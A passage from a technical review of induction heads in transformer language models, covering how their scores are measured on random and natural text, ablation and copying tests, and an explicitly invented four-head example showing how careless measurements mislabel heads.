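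Feucht and colleagues therefore measured attention to the last token of a word as well as to the next token. They also ranked heads by how much their output promoted the copied material. In Llama-2-7B, promoting the next random token correlated with attention to the next token (r = 0.63), while promoting later parts of a word correlated with attention to its last token (r = 0.44). The two rankings had little overlap at the top, though head 11.2 ranked third for copying single tokens and also attended to the ends of words.

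Their test sequences could serve as a useful step between random tokens and prose. They took a document from the Pile, a large collection of text, and shuffled its tokens. Shuffling keeps the document's vocabulary and word frequencies but destroys its grammar and most of its meaning. If a head's score changes between random and shuffled tokens, vocabulary is the likely cause. A further change between shuffled and ordinary text would probably come from word order, meaning or the placement of repeats.

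Even the identity of the attended token can mislead. In one text about Zambia, Luger and colleagues saw a head attend from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of that "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

### Preferences among several earlier occurrences

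In ordinary text, a token has often appeared more than once before, and heads differ in which of these earlier occurrences they use. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Head 1 attended mainly to the latest repetition, head 6 to the first, and head 4 to all of them about equally. Head 7 also spread its attention over all the repetitions, but included the tokens around each target. A score that counts only the most recent occurrence would rank head 1 far above head 6. However, the phrase always had the same length, so attending a fixed distance back could also explain head 1's pattern.

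When Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words of the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In a harder test, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed each one three times in random order. The versions contain the same tokens, so a head that matches only the current token should attend to all of them equally. Most of the heads attended more to the version that matched the current one.

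Head 7 attended evenly at first and switched to the matching version after the first three phrases. Saanum and Schulz suggest that it learns from its errors as the sequence goes on. A simpler explanation is that a head can't attend more to a matching version before one has appeared. In an order such as A, B, A, only the third phrase has an earlier match. Comparing later phrases that have equal numbers of earlier matches would distinguish the two explanations.

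Matching several tokens instead of one is enough to produce much of this behaviour. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* took the two-layer model from Farrell's experiments and tested it on sequences of the form A X B … C X D … A X. Matching only X would not distinguish B from D, but the model gave B a probability of 0.065 and D only 0.013. B's advantage shrank as more shared tokens separated A from the end of the sequence, and in the longest sequences D was slightly more probable. The model's look-back-two head seems to supply the extra context.

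Kissane and colleagues found that two heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small differ in how their scores depend on the number of matching tokens. On random tokens, head 5.5 scored 0.7 when only one token matched, while head 5.1 scored less than 0.3 and rose above 0.7 with longer matches. They then took examples from the training data with at least two matching tokens and replaced one of them with a random token, so that only the current token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

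This is one reason a head's scores could differ between the two kinds of text. In a repeated random block, every query after the first few comes at the end of a long match, while many repeats in prose match only a single word. A head like 5.1 would score high on the block and low on prose while following the same rule in both. Grouping the natural-text queries by the number of matching tokens would show this directly.

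### Text, speech and mixed tokens

Pouw and colleagues studied how the score depends on input type in SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B further trained on mixed speech and text. The model converts audio into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so speech can contain exact repeats, as text can. They repeated blocks of 50 text tokens, 50 speech tokens, or 25 of each in mixed order, and averaged the scores over 25 sequences. High scores appeared in similar places in the model for all three inputs, but their strength varied. The original Llama-2-7B generally scored higher than SpiritLM, so the speech training may have weakened induction.

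They also scored the heads on well-formed prompts, in which the model sees two sentences with their spoken versions and then has to speak a third. Of the 50 highest-scoring heads for speech, 25 were also in the top 50 for text. With 1,024 heads, only two or three would be in both lists by chance, so many heads clearly handle both. It is less certain how many of the others specialise, because noise can move heads near the cut-off into or out of the top 50. All the scoring prompts also used the same target sentence.

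Pouw and colleagues report that scores on these prompts are distributed similarly to scores on random tokens. This supports using random tokens to find candidate heads in this model, although a similar distribution doesn't guarantee that the same heads score high. The prompts also follow a template with recurring markers, which makes them very different from free prose.

The choice of denominator affects comparisons between input types. Pouw and colleagues divide the total attention by the number of speech or text tokens. If that number includes tokens with no earlier occurrence, the score rises when the input contains more repeats, even if the head attends to each one in the same way. The ranking of heads within one input type would not change. The problem is worse in their comparison of speaking rates, which uses undivided totals. The top speech heads attended relatively more to matching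 tokens in slow speech, but slow speech also contains more repeated tokens.

The difference in half of the top heads matters for studies that choose heads on one kind of input and test them on another. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* selects heads using random text tokens, but its speech input consists of embeddings rather than vocabulary tokens, so exact matching has no direct equivalent there. The selection could miss heads that find repetition only in speech.

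### Agreement and disagreement

Crosbie and Shutova's highest score of 0.98 on random tokens isn't directly comparable with the 0.25 in *Through the Bottleneck*, because the scores come from different models and even the same head would usually score lower on prose. We can still compare whether the head's score clearly exceeds its control on each kind of text.

| Random tokens | Ordinary text | Conclusion | Next check |
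|---|---|---|---|
| Above control | Above control | The head matches tokens in both settings | What the head writes |
| Above control | Near control | The head can match tokens but rarely does so on this text | Longer matches, other kinds of text, attention to BOS |
| Near control | Above control | The head may need real words, or a confound remains | Edited text and same-lag controls |
| Near control | Near control | The tests found no exact-token induction | Rhymes, translations and ends of words |

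Agreement is good evidence because the two tests tend to give false positives for different reasons. A fixed-lag head can score well on a block with a constant period, but repeats in prose occur at many distances. Attending to related words can raise a head's score on prose, but a block of random tokens has no such words to attend to. Few heads would pass both tests without matching tokens. Passing both still doesn't show that induction is the head's main function, since the natural-text score includes only queries with a repeat.

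When the scores disagree, neither is automatically right. Luger and colleagues describe a head that tends to attend to the item that doesn't belong. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one foreign city in each list. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text the pattern was far less clear, and some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places. The controlled sentences isolated a real mechanism, but it accounted for only part of what the head did.

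## Testing whether the head does the work

A head can attend to the right token on both random blocks and prose and still have little effect on the model's predictions. Its output to the residual stream also depends on its value and output matrices, and later layers may use that output, cancel it or be unaffected by it.

In each of two small models, Olsson and colleagues found a head whose induction score did not match the effect of removing it. In a six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed in-context learning in the opposite direction from removing the others. In a six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head had much the same effect as undoing the training during which induction heads form. The researchers could not explain either result.

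### Reading what the head writes

The copying test checks whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. The model's unembedding matrix has one vector u_t for each token t, and the dot product of u_t with the residual stream gives that token's logit. For a head whose output at position i is h_i, the direct effect on the attended token B is

$$c_i = u_B \cdot h_i - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t} u_t \cdot h_i$$

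where V is the size of the vocabulary. Subtracting the average matters because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. A positive value means that the head favours B over a typical token.

*Interpretability in the Wild* applied a version without the subtraction to GPT-2 small, using blocks of 100 random tokens that each appeared twice. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the highest induction scores and among the 20 heads, out of 144, that contributed most to the correct next token. Both are induction heads by the 2022 definition.

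These two rankings are not independent. A head that puts more attention on B collects more of B's value vector, so it can contribute more to B's logit even if its output matrices copy only weakly. The same paper's test of name mover heads avoids this problem. The test simulates perfect attention to a name by passing the residual stream at that name directly through the head's value and output matrices, then checks whether the name is among the five highest logits. The three name movers passed on more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Running this test on heads 5.5 and 6.9 with random tokens would separate what they write from where they attend.

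Olsson and colleagues calculate the copying score on a sample of 25 random tokens with no repeats. They set negative logit changes to zero, then rescale the attended token's share of the total increase to run from -1 to 1. If a head raised the tokens' logits without regard to where it attended, the attended token would get about 4% of the total increase, for a score of roughly -0.9. A score of 0 is therefore well above chance, and the translation head's 0.20 is much better than it looks. A negative score doesn't prove that a head suppresses the token it finds, because the calculation discards decreases.

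The weights offer a check that needs no test text. In an attention-only model, the product of the unembedding, output, value and embedding matrices gives the effect of attending to each token on every logit. Olsson and colleagues summarise its eigenvalues λ_k as

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture, so a value near 1 indicates copying. In their small attention-only models, this measure correlated well with the copying score, and the trace of the query-key weights correlated well with the induction score. In models with MLPs, the check is less reliable because the head no longer reads plain token embeddings. All of these tests cover only the direct path to the logits. The translation head didn't always promote the right word directly, and Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers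 process its output further.

A head that copies on random tokens can do something else in a sentence. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the two induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Copying "went" would not help, because the answer is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with their output on other sentences. When the names in those sentences were in different positions, the drop in the model's preference for the right name was at least 88% as large as the drop from replacing the output of the next heads in the circuit. When only the names differed, it was less than 8% as large. On these sentences, the heads mainly pass the position of the first "John" to later heads.

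### Ways to remove a head

An intervention tests whether the rest of the model needs what the head writes. The common types remove different things.

| Intervention | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The head's output becomes zero | Later layers may depend on its average output |
| Mean ablation | The output becomes its average over reference texts | The result depends on the choice of texts |
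| Pattern-preserving ablation | The output becomes zero, but later heads keep their original attention patterns | It misses the head's influence on where later heads attend |
| Attention knockout | Selected attention weights become zero and the others grow to fill the row | The redistributed attention can do damage of its own |

Zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output. If a head adds roughly the same vector everywhere, later layers can rely on that vector as a constant, and removing it may harm predictions unrelated to the head's function. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports noisy results from zero ablation and uses mean ablation instead. By contrast, if a head attends mostly to a sink on text without repeats, it already writes almost nothing there, so zeroing it may change little.

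Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference texts. Every sentence in the Mary and John task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated. The researchers therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, and did so separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar. For induction, the reference texts should contain no repeats.

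Pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs. The first saves every attention pattern, and the second sets the tested head's output to zero while forcing all heads to use the saved patterns. In the toy block A B C D, ordinary zeroing of the previous-token head removes the information that B followed A, so the induction head no longer attends to position 2 and B's logit falls. With the patterns preserved, the induction head still attends to position 2 and copies B, so the previous-token head appears to contribute nothing to this prediction.

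Olsson and colleagues used the pattern-preserving method for their main results. They concluded that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models comes from induction heads. The induction heads in those models are in the last layer, so there are no later heads whose patterns could change, and the choice of method does not affect the results for induction heads. But the pattern-preserving method could greatly understate the importance of the previous-token heads that supply the induction heads' keys.

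Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, also needs care, because removing most heads other than induction heads increased it. Suppose removing a head raises the loss from 4.0 to 4.3 at token 50 and from 3.6 to 3.7 at token 500. The model has become worse at both positions, but the gap has grown from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues suggest that in-context learning takes over some predictions the model would otherwise have made differently. Reporting both losses along with the gap would show whether the model had become worse overall.

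Path patching is more selective than the methods in the table. It replaces a head's output along one route, such as the route into another head's keys, and holds the other heads' outputs fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* used it to trace the keys of GPT-2 small's induction heads to heads 4.11 and 2.2, which both attend mainly to the previous token. The paper found no significant effect through the queries. These results support the ordinary two-head circuit over the pointer-arithmetic version that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, at least on the indirect-object sentences the paper tested.

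### When other heads take over

A head can contribute to a behavior even if removing it has little effect. When researchers removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before now compensated. The researchers guess that the model learned to do this because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training.

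Removing heads one at a time can understate their combined effect. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, removing each of the four heads that retrieve the code word lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, a total of 37, but removing all four together lowered it by 69. A researcher who tested the heads only one at a time would have dismissed at least two of them.

Because heads interact through MLPs, removing a head can make it look less or more important than it is. Olsson and colleagues point out that an MLP layer might work with input from either of two heads, so removing just one has no effect. Removing a head can also shift the inputs of later neurons and stop them working, even if the head had no meaningful role.

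### Removing the top-scoring heads

In the best-known test of this kind on larger models, Crosbie and Shutova ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by induction score and removed the top 1% and 3%. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over 500 samples of 3,000 tokens, each made by joining sentences from a collection of written and spoken English.

The models then had to learn a rule from labelled examples in the prompt. In the repetition task, a repeating sequence such as X H X H has the label "Foo" and a random sequence has the label "Bar". In the word tasks, the label depends on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The test pair never reused the words of an example pair with the same categories, so copying a whole earlier line was not enough. For comparison, Crosbie and Shutova removed the same number of randomly chosen heads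 from the same layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, 2 labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 67.2 | 97.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, 4 labels, 20 examples | 81.3 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 42.3 | 68.6 |
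| InternLM2, repetition, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, 2 labels, 10 examples | 99.0 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 94.1 | 98.7 |

(The word-pair rows are for the second of two sets of categories.)

With two labels, guessing gives 50%, so the intact Llama model is 41.3 points above chance on repetition. Removing about ten high-scoring heads eliminates 77% of that advantage, compared with 13% for random heads. Removing about 31 high-scoring heads eliminates 96%, compared with 28% for random heads. This is strong evidence that the high-scoring heads matter for the task. The effect is smaller in InternLM2, and near-perfect starting accuracy may hide some of the damage on the easier word task.

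Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks, compared with no examples. On a task about recognising subjective sentences, removing the top 1% of Llama's heads cut that improvement by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task, removing the top heads cut the improvement by 113%, so the examples now made the model less accurate. Llama's results on hate speech detection were an exception to this pattern. InternLM2 was also an exception on one task, where removing a random 3% of heads reduced the improvement more than removing the top 3%, partly because the random removal had increased accuracy without examples.

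### Blocking only the induction pattern

Removing a whole head also removes anything else it does. Crosbie and Shutova therefore ran a second experiment that left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that matched the induction pattern. Before the softmax, the method sets the chosen scores to minus infinity:

$$z[i,j] = -\infty \quad \text{if } j \text{ directly follows an earlier token of the same kind as } i$$

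"The same kind" is looser here than an exact match. It covers word categories, labels, line breaks and colons in the word tasks, and only the last three in the letter tasks. (The formula in the paper has the two positions the wrong way round and would block an entry that the causal mask already blocks, but the large effects show that the code must have blocked the right ones.)

Blocking the pattern in Llama's top 3% of heads reduced accuracy on repetition from 91.3% to 58.7%, close to the 51.5% after removing the heads. On the two-label word task, accuracy was 81.1% after blocking the pattern and 67.2% after removing the heads. In InternLM2, blocking the pattern usually did more harm than removing the heads. On repetition, for example, accuracy was 61.2% after blocking and 72.5% after removal.

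Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads mostly use the induction pattern and depend on it. Redistributed attention could also explain the InternLM2 result. Each row of attention weights must still sum to 1, so a blocked head moves its attention to other tokens and may output misleading information, whereas mean ablation makes the head's output neutral. Blocking an equal number of other weights in the same heads would show how much damage redistribution does, but the main comparison lacks this control.

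The experiment is also only weak evidence that the heads *find* their targets by induction. The token after an earlier colon is a label, so any head that collects labels from the examples has to attend to it. Blocking those positions would damage such a head even if it located the labels in some other way.

### Choosing the random heads

The random control shows what removing any similar set of heads would do. It needs as many heads from each layer as the tested set has, because removing heads does more damage in some layers than in others. It should also exclude every head that does the job under test, including those that narrowly missed selection.

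Crosbie and Shutova match the layers and average over three random sets, but they don't say whether they excluded the high-scoring heads from the draw. If a layer of 32 heads contains k of the top heads, k heads drawn at random from it will include k²/32 of them on average. With two top heads in each layer, a random set of 31 would contain about two top heads. This overlap would make the control slightly too harmful, so the comparison would understate the importance of the high-scoring heads.

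The problem is more serious in Xu's test of the GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. Xu zeroed the six heads whose output varied most with the input and measured how often the model predicted B after the second A. Accuracy fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Zeroing six random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6%, so the control removed about a third of the model's accuracy. The drop from the selected heads was about 2.8 times the drop from the random ones (15.25 points against 5.5), though Xu describes it as about four times as large.

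The control may have removed an induction head. Xu kept the six selected heads out of the draw, but two other heads also passed the threshold for the induction circuit. One of them, L8H6, had a one in three chance of being removed, because the control took three of the nine remaining heads in layer 8. The control also took one of 11 heads in layer 6, which contains the model's strongest previous-token head. The chance that it removed L8H6, the previous-token head or both was 39%. A list of the removed heads would show whether this happened.

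The selected set was also mixed, with three previous-token heads and three induction heads. Removing any one of the previous-token heads reduced performance by at most one percentage point, while removing any one of the induction heads reduced it by 5 to 10 points. These single removals are better evidence about the induction heads than the headline result for all six.

### Baselines with little to lose

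The intact models with about 1 billion active parameters rarely answered correctly. Xu tested each on 2,000 sequences, so the percentages convert to counts of correct answers.

| Model | Intact | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 322 | 17 | 212 |
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 96 | 0 | 26 |

The fall from 20 correct answers to 1 in OLMo 1B is unlikely to be chance, but it is a difference of only 19 sequences in a task the model fails 99% of the time. Removing random heads more than doubled the number of correct answers, so the score can change for reasons unrelated to a specific induction circuit. In OLMoE 1B-7B, removing random heads eliminated 73% of the correct answers. Xu attributes this to other induction-related heads in the same layers. That is plausible, but it would make the random heads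 an unsuitable control.

Accuracy also misses changes in the probability of B when another token remains more likely. If removing a head cuts the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.01 while another token stays at 0.20, accuracy is zero both before and after. The average log-probability of B would show the drop. Repeating a longer block should also help, because it gives the model more evidence that the text is repeating than a single matching token does.

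Xu's best evidence for the larger models comes from ordinary web text. At positions where the correct next token had already appeared, removing OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and reduced the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. This makes it much more likely that the four heads help the model predict the next token, although induction wouldn't necessarily predict a token just because it had appeared earlier.

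Even a clean ablation doesn't show which part of a circuit a head belongs to. When Xu removed eight or nine previous-token heads instead, accuracy on the induction test fell to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.3% in OLMoE. Judged by these numbers alone, the previous-token heads would look like induction heads. The random controls for the two circuits have the same values, 4.40%, 2.20% and 1.30%, even though the circuits differ in size. Xu probably reused the induction-head controls, in which case the previous-token result has no matched control.

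### How much a simple rule explains

Ablation shows that a head matters but doesn't show that it matters *because* of induction. A stricter test replaces the head's behaviour with the behaviour that the explanation predicts. If L stands for the model's loss, the share of the head's effect that the explanation recovers is

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

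Suppose the loss is 3.00 with the head intact, 3.20 with the head removed and 3.07 when the head follows the rule. The rule recovers 0.13 of the 0.20 increase in loss, or 65%, the same share that the simplest attention rule recovered in the Redwood Research replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper.

Redwood Research later developed this approach into a general method, causal scrubbing. To test an explanation of what a component does, the method replaces the component's activity with its activity on other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If the model's performance drops, the component was using information the explanation left out. When causal scrubbing was applied to induction heads in a two-layer model, the simple account again recovered only part of the effect, and more detailed accounts recovered more.

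The replication gives reasons to keep the name "induction head", though it could be called a poor description of a head when a third of its effect comes from something else. Exact matching alone accounts for most of the effect, and the longer matches that recovered a little more are still induction. The heads also copied tokens, with some blurring between words of similar meaning, so part of the remainder may come from looser matches like those that heads in larger models make.

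The 65% figure reflects only where the head attends. The replacement changed the attention scores but not the value and output matrices, so it can't show how much of the effect would survive if the head wrote exact copies. A head could follow the attention rule perfectly and still write something other than the attended token.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

For larger models, researchers disagree most sharply about few-shot learning, which means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite word", from the examples to the answer. Researchers identify these heads by inserting each head's typical output into prompts with scrambled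 examples and measuring how much more likely the right answer becomes.

Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads score high on both the induction and function-vector measures, so removing the top induction heads can also remove function-vector heads. When they excluded these shared heads from the removal, removing induction heads lowered accuracy much less.

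Crosbie and Shutova's results suggest the opposite. Removing about ten induction heads greatly reduced performance, while removing random heads from the same layers reduced it much less. But this comparison doesn't control for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, because a random set would contain few function-vector heads. Blocking the induction pattern doesn't settle the question either, because a function-vector head may also need to read the labels in the examples.

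The two findings may differ partly because the tasks differ. Crosbie and Shutova's labels, "Foo" and "Bar", have no natural connection to the sequences, so the model has to look them up in the prompt, which suits induction. In a task like giving a word's opposite, the answer may not appear in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues' claim also concerned a different measure, the fall in loss over a long text, where repeated names and phrases are common. Induction heads could be essential for that fall but less important for few-shot accuracy.

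Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads and change later. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism. If so, removing induction heads from a trained model would understate how much they helped the model acquire the ability. The most direct way to test the disagreement would be to repeat Crosbie and Shutova's experiment on the same tasks, leaving out the heads that score high on both measures.

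### Stronger signatures and weaker reliance

If induction heads drive in-context learning, training that strengthens induction should improve in-context learning. Sabry and Belz tested this by adding repeated random spans to some models' training data while holding the total amount of computation constant. The added spans increased induction activity but did not consistently improve performance on few-shot tasks.

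When Sabry and Belz removed the top-scoring head in each layer, the models trained only on natural text had the largest relative losses, even though the other models had been trained specifically to copy. They conclude that a model can show strong signs of induction without relying on it more.

The ablation may understate how much the models with added spans rely on induction. If those models spread induction over more heads, removing one head per layer leaves more of it intact. The test then measures how concentrated induction is, and a model could lose less while depending on it just as much. The lack of improvement on few-shot tasks is harder to explain this way, but the models may have already learned as much induction from natural text as those tasks require.

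Removing heads in order of their score until performance stops falling can distinguish how much a model relies on those heads from how few of them it relies on. Xu did this for three models on the synthetic induction test. In OLMo 1B, removing two heads eliminated 95% of the correct answers, and removing more made no difference at first. Pythia 1B lost 94% of its correct answers after three heads were removed, 99% after six and all of them after 11. Removing only two heads from each model would have made Pythia 1B look less reliant on its induction heads, when the main difference is how many heads contribute.

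## Four heads classified from start to finish

The four heads in this example are invented, and so are all their scores. The numbers illustrate how the tests work together and how a single careless measurement can produce the wrong label. The example uses three batches:

- R contains BOS and a block of 50 random tokens that appears twice, so the induction target is always 49 positions back.
- V has the same design, but each sequence has its own period, drawn evenly from 30 to 69.
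- N contains no repetition. Its score is the attention at R's index pairs, 49 positions back.

| Head | Score on R | Score on V | Score on N | Content contrast (R - N) | Sink mass on R | Sink mass on N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| X | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Y | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Z | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Not measured | Not measured |

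Z also gives 0.75 of its attention on R to the duplicate-token position, 50 positions back.

### From scores to labels

The tests work best in this order:

1. Compare R with N. If the score is high on both, the repetition didn't cause it.
2. Compare R with V. If the score collapses when the period varies, the head attends at a fixed lag.
3. If the score is low on R, find out where the rest of the attention goes. The main candidates are BOS and the positions next to the target.
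4. Test what the head writes, then remove it and measure what the model loses.

The last step can't replace the others. If X copies the token it attends to, it raises the logit of the correct next token on R, and removing it makes the model's predictions worse. X would therefore pass both a copying test and an ablation on R, even though on V it would copy from the wrong position in 39 of every 40 periods.

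W has a contrast of 0.79, and its score barely changes on V. A head that attends by lag alone can't average more than 1/40, or 0.025, over 40 equally likely periods, so W must be responding to the tokens. Its sink mass is 0.78 lower on R than on N, almost exactly the amount of attention the target gains. W is a content-matching head that attends to the sink when there is no match.

Real heads behave in much the same way. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, reports that heads 5.1, 7.2 and 8.1 in GPT-2 small give BOS between 0.79 and 0.97 of their attention on ordinary text. When a random block appears twice, their attention to the induction target reaches 0.84 to 0.93 in the second copy. High attention to BOS on ordinary text is therefore no evidence against induction. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026)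 proves that a one-layer softmax model can solve a certain trigger-dependent task with almost no error only if it puts nearly all its attention on BOS at every position without a trigger. The proof doesn't cover deep language models, but the task resembles the one W performs.

X is a fixed-lag head. It scores 0.80 on R, the same as W, but it also scores 0.79 on N. Its score on V is also what a fixed lag would produce, because a weight of 0.80 at lag 49 hits the target in one period out of 40, for an average of 0.02.

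Head Y is harder to label. Its score on R is 40 times its score on N, and varying the period makes no difference, so it responds to matches. But 95% of its attention stays on BOS even when a match is available. On these batches, Y is mostly a sink head with a small induction component.

Y's score is low because it responds less strongly to a match than W does and because its stronger sink leaves the target with a much lower starting weight. If we treat the averages as single weights, a match multiplies the odds of attending to the target by about 400 in W and about 42 in Y. Y would give the target 0.28 of its attention if it had W's response to a match, and 0.30 if it instead had W's starting weight, so the two causes contribute about equally.

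Z's score of 0.75 one position further back than the induction target suggests that it attends to the earlier copy of the current token. It also suggests that the contrast of 0.02 comes from a little of this attention spilling over to the next position, rather than from another small induction component. The 0.75 must be checked with the same controls as an induction score, because a head that always attended 50 positions back would also produce it. If Z scores 0.74 on V at each sequence's own duplicate-token positions and 0.01 on N at lag 50, it is a duplicate-token head.

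*Interpretability in the Wild* reads both diagonals this way for GPT-2 small. On its repeated random blocks, heads 0.1 and 3.0 have two of the three highest scores on the duplicate-token diagonal. This test uses only one period, but the paper had already identified both as duplicate-token heads in short sentences, where the repeated names are much closer together. A third head, 0.10, attends to repeated names in sentences but doesn't stand out on random tokens, so a low score on this diagonal doesn't rule out the behaviour on other text.

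### Four wrong labels

A researcher who measured W only on N would find a sink mass of 0.90 and call W a sink head. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) sorts the heads of the BLOOM models by their attention to BOS. Heads at or below 0.50 are "healthy", those between 0.50 and 0.95 are "BOS-sink", and those above 0.95 are "DEAD" (functionally inert). By these rules, W is BOS-sink on N and healthy on R, while Y is DEAD on N even though it responds to matches.

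The paper argues that its labels hardly depend on the threshold of 0.50, because most heads in BLOOM are either near 0 or above 0.8. This is a good reason not to worry about the exact threshold, but the labels still depend on the text, since W would move from one cluster to the other if the tokens repeated. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found a similar pattern in heads that help a model learn off-by-one addition from examples, many of which attend to BOS, but mostly at positions that don't affect the answer.

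X is indistinguishable from W on R alone. Published tests with a single period have the same weakness. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* repeats 50 random tokens four times and averages over five draws. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also repeats a sequence of 50 random tokens, with four random seeds. X would score high on both tests.

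Some evidence suggests that heads like X are rare among the top scorers in real models. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) calculates ρ, a measure of how strongly a head's weights are coupled to the rotary position encoding. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with higher induction scores tended to have lower ρ (rank correlations of -0.55 to -0.74). The ten strongest induction heads were always in the lowest 7% to 30% of all heads by ρ. Fixed-lag heads should have high ρ, so probably few of these ten were fixed-lag heads. A high ρ would be a reason to doubt a head's induction score, but a low ρ doesn't confirm it, because many heads with low ρ do no induction.

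Y gets its wrong label when the researcher excludes BOS and reports only the rescaled score. Dividing 0.04 by the 0.05 of attention outside BOS gives 0.80, the same as the ordinary scores of W and X. The same calculation on N gives 0.001/0.005, or 0.20, which is about 15 times what uniform attention would give. Because both of N's numbers are rounded, its true rescaled score could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.33. Studies that rescale such heads need to keep more decimal places.

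With the index shifted by one, Z scores 0.75 and looks like a strong induction head. The induction target and BOS take 0.92 of W's attention, so W's score drops to at most 0.08. A researcher who follows the wording in Hoogland and colleagues could make this mistake.

These errors also change the number of heads a study reports. The next table compares the four invented heads' scores with the threshold of 0.3 that Crosbie and Shutova use for Llama-3-8B.

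| Procedure | Heads above 0.3 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Score on R | W, X | 2 |
| Score on R with BOS excluded | W, X, Y | 3 |
| Score on R with the index shifted by one | Z | 1 |
| Score on V | W | 1 |
| Content contrast between R and N | W | 1 |

The shifted index gives the same number of induction heads as the two sound procedures but picks out the wrong head. So if two studies report the same number of induction heads, that is weak evidence that either has found them.

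### What W and Y still need

The evidence so far shows where W attends, but not what it writes. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* requires a positive copying score, calculated from the head's weights, as well as a high matching score. If W fails the copying test, it is a content-matching head but not an induction head under the 2022 definition.

If W passes, an ablation on V would show whether the model relies on W. The attention pattern is a poor guide to this. Li tried to predict which heads matter under ablation from a range of summary statistics, including BOS mass, entropy and properties of the weights, but none worked in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m or Llama-3-8B. Li did not list the induction score among the predictors, so it might do better, but the result gives no reason to skip the ablation. A small effect would be ambiguous, since other heads may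 take over when W is missing.

We also can't tell from the batches how many matching tokens W needs. W could require several, as head 5.1 in GPT-2 small does, and still produce every number in the table.

W may also do other things on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues examined a head that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. It attends from one line break to an earlier one, but it also connects the pieces of split words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two halves of years such as 1776. Testing W on random tokens probably wouldn't reveal a second function of this kind.

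The main uncertainty about Y is whether 4% of its attention is enough to matter. If attention to BOS adds almost nothing to the output and the other value vectors have similar lengths, W writes about 18 times as much as Y (0.88/0.05). Larger value vectors in Y could make up some of the difference, so a copying test should measure the size of the change in the target's logit as well as its sign.

Blocking only the attention to the target would be an especially clean test for Y, because about 99% of the freed attention would go to BOS, where it should do little harm. In W, about 40% of the freed attention would go to ordinary tokens, so the experiment would need a control for the damage this causes.

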